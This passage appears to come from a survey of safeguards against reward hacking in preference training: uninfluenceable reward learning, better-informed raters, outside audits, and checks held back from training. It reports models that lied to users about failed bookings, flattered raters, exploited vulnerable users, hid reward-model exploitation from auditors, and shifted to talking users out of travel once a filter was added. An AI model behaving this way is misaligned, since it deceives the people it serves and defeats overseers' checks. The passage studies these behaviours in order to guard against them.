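One safeguard is to collect labels on behaviour the policy did not choose. In its theoretical form, the agent learns the reward that people would have taught it if a fixed default policy had been acting. Armstrong and colleagues show that this makes any learning process uninfluenceable. In their grid, where each parent answered independently, the default policy asked the mother, and an agent using this method earned 5.0 on average. The ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer, and earned only 2.45 when scored by the mother's answer.

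One safeguard in a preference loop is to label the behaviour of a fixed policy or responses written by people, so that the current policy can't affect which examples the labellers see. But these examples may not cover what the policy does now, so the reward model may again lag behind it. Designers can compromise by also labelling the current policy's outputs, then checking whether a reward model fitted only to the independent examples ranks those outputs differently from one fitted to both. Labelling independent examples doesn't correct the labellers' own mistakes, such as overrating confident answers regardless of who wrote them.

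Better-informed raters can correct mistakes that come from missing information. Showing users the failed booking would remove the reward for lying about it. In *RLHS*, raters gave feedback after seeing simulated outcomes of the model's advice, and this substantially raised the advice's true value and made the model more truthful. When Wen and colleagues trained a policy directly on correctness, it gave more correct answers and misled raters far less often when it was wrong. But more information doesn't help when people knowingly reward flattery, or when the task is too hard for them to judge even with all the facts.

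How well a policy can exploit its raters also depends on how much information it has about them. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about a paid annotator, so it can exploit only weaknesses common among annotators. A user's conversation often contains much more information about that user.

Audits by people outside the loop are useful because the policy hasn't trained on their judgements. In one exercise, four teams investigated a model deliberately trained to exploit reward-model biases and hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the exercise in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* and have released a copy of the model so that others can test auditing methods.

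Auditors also need to examine conversations with vulnerable users. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the harmful behaviour. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores were no different from the original model's. A random sample of 100 conversations with the actual users would have an 87% chance of including at least one vulnerable user, but an auditor would still have to recognise the harm.

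An audit becomes less independent if developers train on its findings. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which the filter was less likely to catch. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy task. Developers therefore need some checks whose results they never use for training.
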